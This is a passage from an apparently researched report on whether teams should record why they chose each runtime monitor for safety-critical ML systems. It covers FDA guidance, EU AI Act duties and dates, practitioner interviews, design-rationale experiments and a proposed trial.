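The supplement's guidance on metrics is stronger. Developers who base a safety requirement on a performance metric should justify that choice in terms of patient safety, including the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The supplement also warns that a high overall score can hide poor results on rare conditions.

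For example, suppose a model is tested on 1,000 cancers, 10 of them a rare variant. It finds 980 of the 990 common cancers and 2 of the 10 rare ones, or 98.2% overall. If it stopped finding the rare variant, the overall rate would fall only to 98.0%. A team that has to justify its metric should notice this and measure the rare variant separately. If the team then monitors the same measure in hospitals, the written justification for the metric also justifies the monitor. If the team monitors a proxy such as brightness instead, someone still has to explain how the proxy relates to that measure.

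The FDA's draft guidance focuses on how to monitor. It recommends that a performance monitoring plan describe how the developer will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance and investigate their causes, and how it will deploy corrections. The plan is a way to control the device's risks, so a careful developer would connect each monitor to a risk in its risk management file. The draft doesn't expressly call for developers to justify each monitored variable, although an FDA reviewer could ask them to.

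The FDA also uses the term "impact assessment", but with a different meaning. A manufacturer can seek approval in advance for specified changes to a device, such as retraining, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In the plan's impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the proposed changes. An assessor responding to an alert has to deal with a change that may not be in any plan.

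### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the only law among the seven documents. It places most duties on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging and set up post-market monitoring that continues throughout the system's lifetime.

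Under Article 72, this monitoring must collect and analyse data that let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider doesn't have to write a safety case or connect each variable to a claim.

Several points in Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, could still prompt a provider to write down its reasons.

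| Point in Annex IV | What the provider must document | What a later assessor might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions | The reason for a monitor, if the provider doesn't consider it a key design choice |
| 3 | Monitoring and control of the system, and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Which outcome each monitor should reveal |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Why an alert occurs at a particular value |
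| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | Which monitors each change made obsolete |
| 9 | The system for evaluating performance in use, including the monitoring plan | How the plan relates to the assumptions under point 2(b) |

The last gap can matter even when the documentation is complete. For example, the Act classifies software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency as high-risk. A provider might train such software mainly on adults and record this assumption under point 2(b). Its monitoring plan, under point 9, might track the average age of patients and trigger an investigation if that average changes by more than five years.

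Initially, 10% of patients are children with an average age of 8, and the adults' average is 52. The overall average is

0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 52 = 47.6.

The average patient age could fall to about 41 because children now make up 25% of patients, or because the average adult is now 45. The first change casts doubt on the assumption about adults, but the second may not. An assessor who knows why the provider monitors age will immediately check the share of children. If the file doesn't link the monitor to the assumption, she has an assumption in one part of the file and an alert that refers to another part. Once she sees the link, she may also notice that the share of children would have been a better variable to monitor.

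Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, full access to the documentation and data sets where they need it for their work. Even with that access, an inspector can't recover a reason that the provider never recorded. For many systems, the provider carries out its own assessment before sale, and Annex VI requires it to verify that its monitoring is consistent with the technical documentation. In the triage example, the monitor and the documentation are consistent, so the link would still be missing after this check.

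Article 12 of the Act requires systems to log events relevant to identifying risks and to post-market monitoring. Providers have to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but they generally have to keep logs for only six months. An assessor who investigates a slow decline after a year might therefore have complete design documentation but no logs from the months when the decline began. The monitor record should specify how long the team needs the logs, because a threshold based on a year of data requires at least a year of logs.

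Article 73 adds duties after a serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, it must inform the authorities first. A team that retrains the model after a serious incident and overwrites the old version could break this rule. Keeping the old model, its monitor records and the monitor thresholds would help the team comply.

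### Dates and the missing template

Most of these duties do not apply directly to self-driving cars. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act cover high-risk AI in products governed by certain other EU laws, including those on motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft. The amended list also includes machinery, so the same limit applies to factory robots. Requirements for these products will come mainly from their own sector's rules.

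For other high-risk systems, the dates changed with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules on classification, technical documentation and logging now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and safety components in the supply of electricity.
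- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act from the rules that the Omnibus postponed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reads the amended law as applying Articles 72 and 73 from 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. This reading follows the structure of the text but is hard to put into practice, because the rule that classifies a product's AI as high-risk doesn't apply until August 2028, and neither do the requirements that the provider must evaluate the system against under Article 72. The tracker is not an official source, and a manufacturer shouldn't rely on either the 2026 or the 2028 date without legal advice.

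The Omnibus also changed the template for monitoring plans. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding measure by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of elements every plan must include. In its proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission presented removing this harmonised plan as a way to give providers more flexibility. Under the amended Article 72, the Commission must instead adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, describes the template as voluntary.

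A binding list could have required providers across the EU market to give a reason for each monitored variable. The Commission can still include a column for these reasons in the template, but providers will be free to leave it out. Providers of medical devices and some other products may also build the AI Act's requirements into their existing monitoring plans, if the level of protection is equivalent.

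If the Commission meets its deadline, the template will appear only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. By then, many teams will have chosen their monitors, and those that waited for the template before recording their reasons will have to reconstruct them from memory.

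## Is there evidence that written rationale improves later assessment?

The law rarely requires a written reason for each monitor, so teams need some other justification for the time it takes to write one. There doesn't seem to be an experiment in which people assess the same alerts with and without a monitor's rationale, which would be the best evidence. The nearest evidence comes from software design, where several experiments suggest that people understand a design better, or make better decisions about changing it, when they can read the original designers' reasons. A similar benefit for monitors is plausible, but nobody knows how large it would be.

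### What practitioners find difficult

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who worked on critical ML systems. The interviewees came from universities and from five companies in fields such as automated driving and telecommunications. From the interviews, the researchers identified 17 challenges in six groups, five of which concern monitors. The last column of the table is inferred from what the interviewees reported.

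| Group of challenges | What interviewees reported | Difficulty for the author of a monitor rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Poor insight into how models fail | Four could see only what went into the model and what came out | She may not know which failure the monitor should reveal |
| Missing conditions for runtime checks | Five had trouble defining metrics for the model | She can't justify a threshold |
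| Missing guidelines for data selection | They had no clear measure of how varied the data were | She can't define which inputs the evidence covers |
| Overhead of monitoring | Cars have little spare computing power, and a second check can reject correct detections | The real reason for choosing a variable may be that it was cheap |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Safety often depended on the monitor instead of the model and monitor together | The safety case may make few claims about the model |

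A functional safety manager said of the confidence scores that many monitors use, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" A team has to answer that question in its monitor rationale, and if it can't, the record will be poor however good the template is. Sometimes another company has the answer. One developer said his team's model was a black box because the supplier wouldn't share the details.

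*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind these interviews, also reports a lack of communication and differing understandings of the word "runtime". With only ten interviewees, the study can't show how common any of these problems are. It also concerns people who specify monitors, whose difficulties may differ from those of people who answer alerts.

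Published work on monitoring rarely aims to meet those people's needs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 sources, including 36 from "grey literature" such as company blogs and tool documentation. Its table of goals lists 45 sources under detecting a decline in the model's performance, 27 under keeping the system safe and reliable, 12 under diagnosing issues, 9 under offering guidelines and 1 under standardising monitoring requirements. None of the table's 25 goals is to record why somebody chose a variable, although a source could still discuss this.

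The grey literature cites declining performance as a motivation for monitoring more often than the formal literature does (28% against 13%), and safety violations less often (8% against 17%). A team that learns monitoring from tool vendors will therefore probably start with accuracy and drift, and may never connect either to a safety claim. Naveed and colleagues also describe an earlier review of AI monitoring in healthcare that examined the reasons for choosing monitoring strategies and found little evidence or practical guidance.

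There is better evidence that impact assessment needs improvement. For *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues collected 97 valid responses about how companies assess the effect of changes on safety evidence. They identified over 20 areas for improvement and concluded that companies should probably manage the evolution of their safety cases better. No respondent reported a commercial tool that handled every type of evidence. The survey covers critical systems in general and doesn't establish that written rationale would solve these problems.

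### Experiments with software designers

According to *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, very few studies provide evidence on whether more rationale leads to better quality. Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006) ran one such study, reported in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*. Its set-up partly resembles an impact assessment. Fifty master's students took over the design of an imaginary hospital system whose requirements had changed and whose original designers had left. Each student reconsidered two earlier decisions, with the original rationale for one and only the original choice for the other. The students then met in teams of five to settle all their decisions.

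| Result | With rationale | Without rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Average time for individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Correct decisions by teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time for teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

Both differences in correctness were statistically significant, but neither difference in time was. The team figures were six out of nine with the rationale and one out of nine without it. This difference looks dramatic partly because each result combined five linked decisions and only nine teams' data were usable.

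The study counted the most common answer as correct, which weakens these results. Each decision went to ten students, five of whom had the rationale. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken rationale leads four of those five to choose option A, and two of the other five also choose it. Option A would then be the most common answer, with six votes out of ten. The scores would be 80% with the rationale and 40% without, so the mistaken rationale would appear to have doubled the students' accuracy. Falessi and colleagues report that the most common answer was also the most useful one in every case, but this was their own judgement.

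The rationale also came in an unusually helpful form. It gave a score for the importance of each goal and for how well each option met it, and designers could multiply these scores and add up the results. Suppose option A scores 2 for security and 5 for speed, while option B scores 5 and 2. If security has an importance of 2 and speed 4, the totals are

A: 2 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 24

B: 2 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 18.

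If the customer then raises security to 5 and lowers speed to 2, A falls to 20 and B rises to 29. A student with the old scores can find the new answer by repeating the calculation. A monitor record gives an assessor no such simple method for deciding which claims an alert affects, so it will probably help her less.

An earlier experiment that Falessi and colleagues cite is closer to an impact assessment because it involved predicting the effects of a change. Seventeen people from industry and universities worked on realistic changes to two complex embedded systems. For one system, those with a design rationale were significantly faster and more accurate. For the other, the results were inconclusive. The rationale may not have helped, or 17 people may have been too few to tell.

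*An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* (2025) summarises two more controlled experiments, in which documented design decisions improved people's understanding of a software architecture but did not change how long they took. Together, the experiments provide more evidence that rationale improves the quality of assessments than that it speeds them up.

Some of the benefit may come simply from showing people where to look. In other controlled experiments, people who had links between the parts of a software design found the parts affected by a change more completely and with fewer errors than people without the links. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a record containing only the identifier of the claim that depends on it.

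The clearest null result comes from *A Study of Documentation for Software Architecture* (Ernst and Robillard, 2023), in which 65 participants used either a narrative essay or a structured document to answer questions about a software system's architecture. The study found no significant association between the format and the quality of the answers. Previous exposure to the system's source code mattered most. Since both groups had documentation, the study doesn't test whether documentation helps. But it suggests that a team could write its monitor rationales as ordinary paragraphs without much loss, provided that the paragraphs contain the same information.

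In *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008) asked another fifty students which kinds of information they needed for five tasks, including impact analysis. Averaged over the tasks, 72% considered the alternatives to a decision necessary, 67% the arguments for it and 49% the assumptions behind it. The figure for alternatives gives some support to listing rejected variables in a monitor record. The figure for assumptions is a poor guide for safety work, where one false assumption can undermine every claim that depends on it. All three figures describe what students felt they needed, and the study did not measure whether their answers got worse without that information.

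Participants in the design experiments knew that something had changed, whereas someone assessing a monitor may have to work out whether an alert reflects a change in the model, the surroundings or the monitor itself. A written rationale could therefore be more useful to the assessor, because it may contain facts about the proxy that she couldn't find elsewhere. But it may contain few such facts if its writer understood the model as little as some of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed.

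### Objections to keeping monitor records

Even in a well-organised safety case, GSN has no standard place to note the weaknesses of a proxy, so a monitor such as the missed-detections count still needs a full record. For a direct measurement such as the software version, a link to the relevant part of the diagram may be enough.

An outdated record can also do more harm than a missing one, because an assessor may use an old baseline without checking it. Falessi and colleagues list such inconsistencies among the reasons companies avoid documenting rationale. The 2006 technique reduced the work of updating by keeping the importance of each goal separate from the scores of each option, so a change in requirements affected only one of them. Students took an average of 17 minutes to document a decision and 3 minutes to update it. Monitor records could similarly separate facts about the sensor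 from facts about the model, since a new model often leaves the sensor unchanged. Someone still has to update the records during each release review.

The objection about cost is harder to answer, because the people who write a rationale are usually busy with a deadline and are often not the ones who benefit from it later. Suppose a system has nine monitors. Each record takes two hours to write and a quarter of an hour to check every three months. Over three years, the work takes

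9 × (2 + 12 × 0.25) = 45 hours.

If there are 12 alerts in that time, and the records improve assessments as much as the rationale improved the individual students' decisions, the team avoids

12 × (0.86 − 0.64) ≈ 2.6 wrong assessments,

at a cost of about 17 hours each. That is cheap compared with retraining a model unnecessarily, and far cheaper than leaving a dangerous car on the road. If the effect is only a quarter as large, each avoided error costs about 68 hours. A team might then reasonably keep full records only for the monitors that guard against serious harm. The argument for records therefore depends on the size of an effect that nobody has measured for monitors.

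A rationale can be useful even if it is written after the monitor was chosen. The rationale in the experiment with 17 participants was retrospective, and it helped with one of the two systems. Critics could also doubt whether the reasons are genuine, because an engineer who already has brightness data can easily invent an argument for monitoring brightness. The danger is that the author will omit the weaknesses of a monitor she has already decided to keep. A colleague can check for this by starting from the claim and listing what he would want to measure, before he sees what the team chose.

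Old correspondence can help too. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) describes an analysis of 156 emails about software architecture that identified nine types of design rationale. A dated email is better evidence of why a team chose a variable than an explanation written for an audit two years later. If the team chose it because the data were available, the record should include that reason. An assessor who reads "chosen because the cars already log it; relationship to missed detections unknown" will know that an alert is weak evidence of missed detections.

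A tidy record could also make people too confident. If its list of known monitor failures includes late data, an assessor may find some late data and stop looking. A team may believe that a complete set of records means a complete set of monitors, although a hazard like the incomplete tissue map in prostate diagnosis could be missing from every record. The design experiments don't rule out this problem because they based correctness on the most common answer, which can't distinguish people who understood a rationale from people who simply followed it. The best way to address this is to run tests with records that contain deliberate mistakes.

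Written rationale may also go unread. *An Explanation of Software Architecture Explanations* reports, based on earlier research, that architecture documentation may go unused, especially where it replaces feedback from continuing development. The alert could include the rationale, so that the assessor would at least not have to remember that it exists.

### How could researchers test monitor rationale directly?

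A trial could use one realistic safety case, perhaps with 60 claims, and 42 safety engineers who had not worked on the system. Each would assess six triggers, with the whole safety case available throughout. The information supplied with the triggers would vary:

- For two triggers, the engineer would receive only the variable, its value and the threshold.
- For two, she would also receive the identifier and wording of the dependent claim.
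- For two, she would receive the full monitor record.

The organisers would rotate the triggers so that each appeared equally often in each form, and no engineer would assess the same trigger twice. One form should include the claim without the rest of the record, because otherwise a benefit from the link could be mistaken for a benefit from the reasons. The organisers should also ask engineers about their previous experience with similar systems, given how much familiarity mattered in the study by Ernst and Robillard.

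For each trigger, the organisers would invent a cause, such as a badly aligned camera. Before the trial, a separate panel of experts who knew the full facts would agree which claims each cause affected, so the scores would not depend on the most popular answer.

The main scores would be the affected claims found, the false attributions and the time taken. Suppose a trigger affects 8 claims, and an engineer lists 10, of which 6 are right. She has found 75% of the affected claims and made 4 false attributions. The F-measure, a common way to combine the two, is twice the number of correct answers divided by the number listed plus the number actually affected:

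2 × 6 ÷ (10 + 8) ≈ 0.67.

An engineer who listed all 60 claims would find all 8 affected ones but score only 2 × 8 ÷ (60 + 8) ≈ 0.24. Researchers should also report the separate scores, because missing an affected claim may be much more dangerous than checking an extra one.

The number of engineers depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. Suppose the full record increases the share of affected claims found by 10 percentage points compared with the link alone, and this difference varies between engineers with a standard deviation of 20 points. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

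(1.96 + 1.28)² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 42 engineers.

To test for false confidence, the organisers could add a seventh trigger and give half the engineers a record with an error, such as a baseline from an older detector. The other half would receive no record. All the engineers would rate their confidence in their answers. If those with the faulty record were more confident and less accurate, that would support the objection, although a trial with 21 engineers in each group would detect only a large difference. At 40 minutes per trigger, the trial would take each engineer less than five hours.

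Records that researchers write carefully for an experiment will probably be better than those a busy team writes before a launch. A follow-up could therefore repeat the comparison using real records from several companies a year after deployment, with any gaps and outdated numbers left in.
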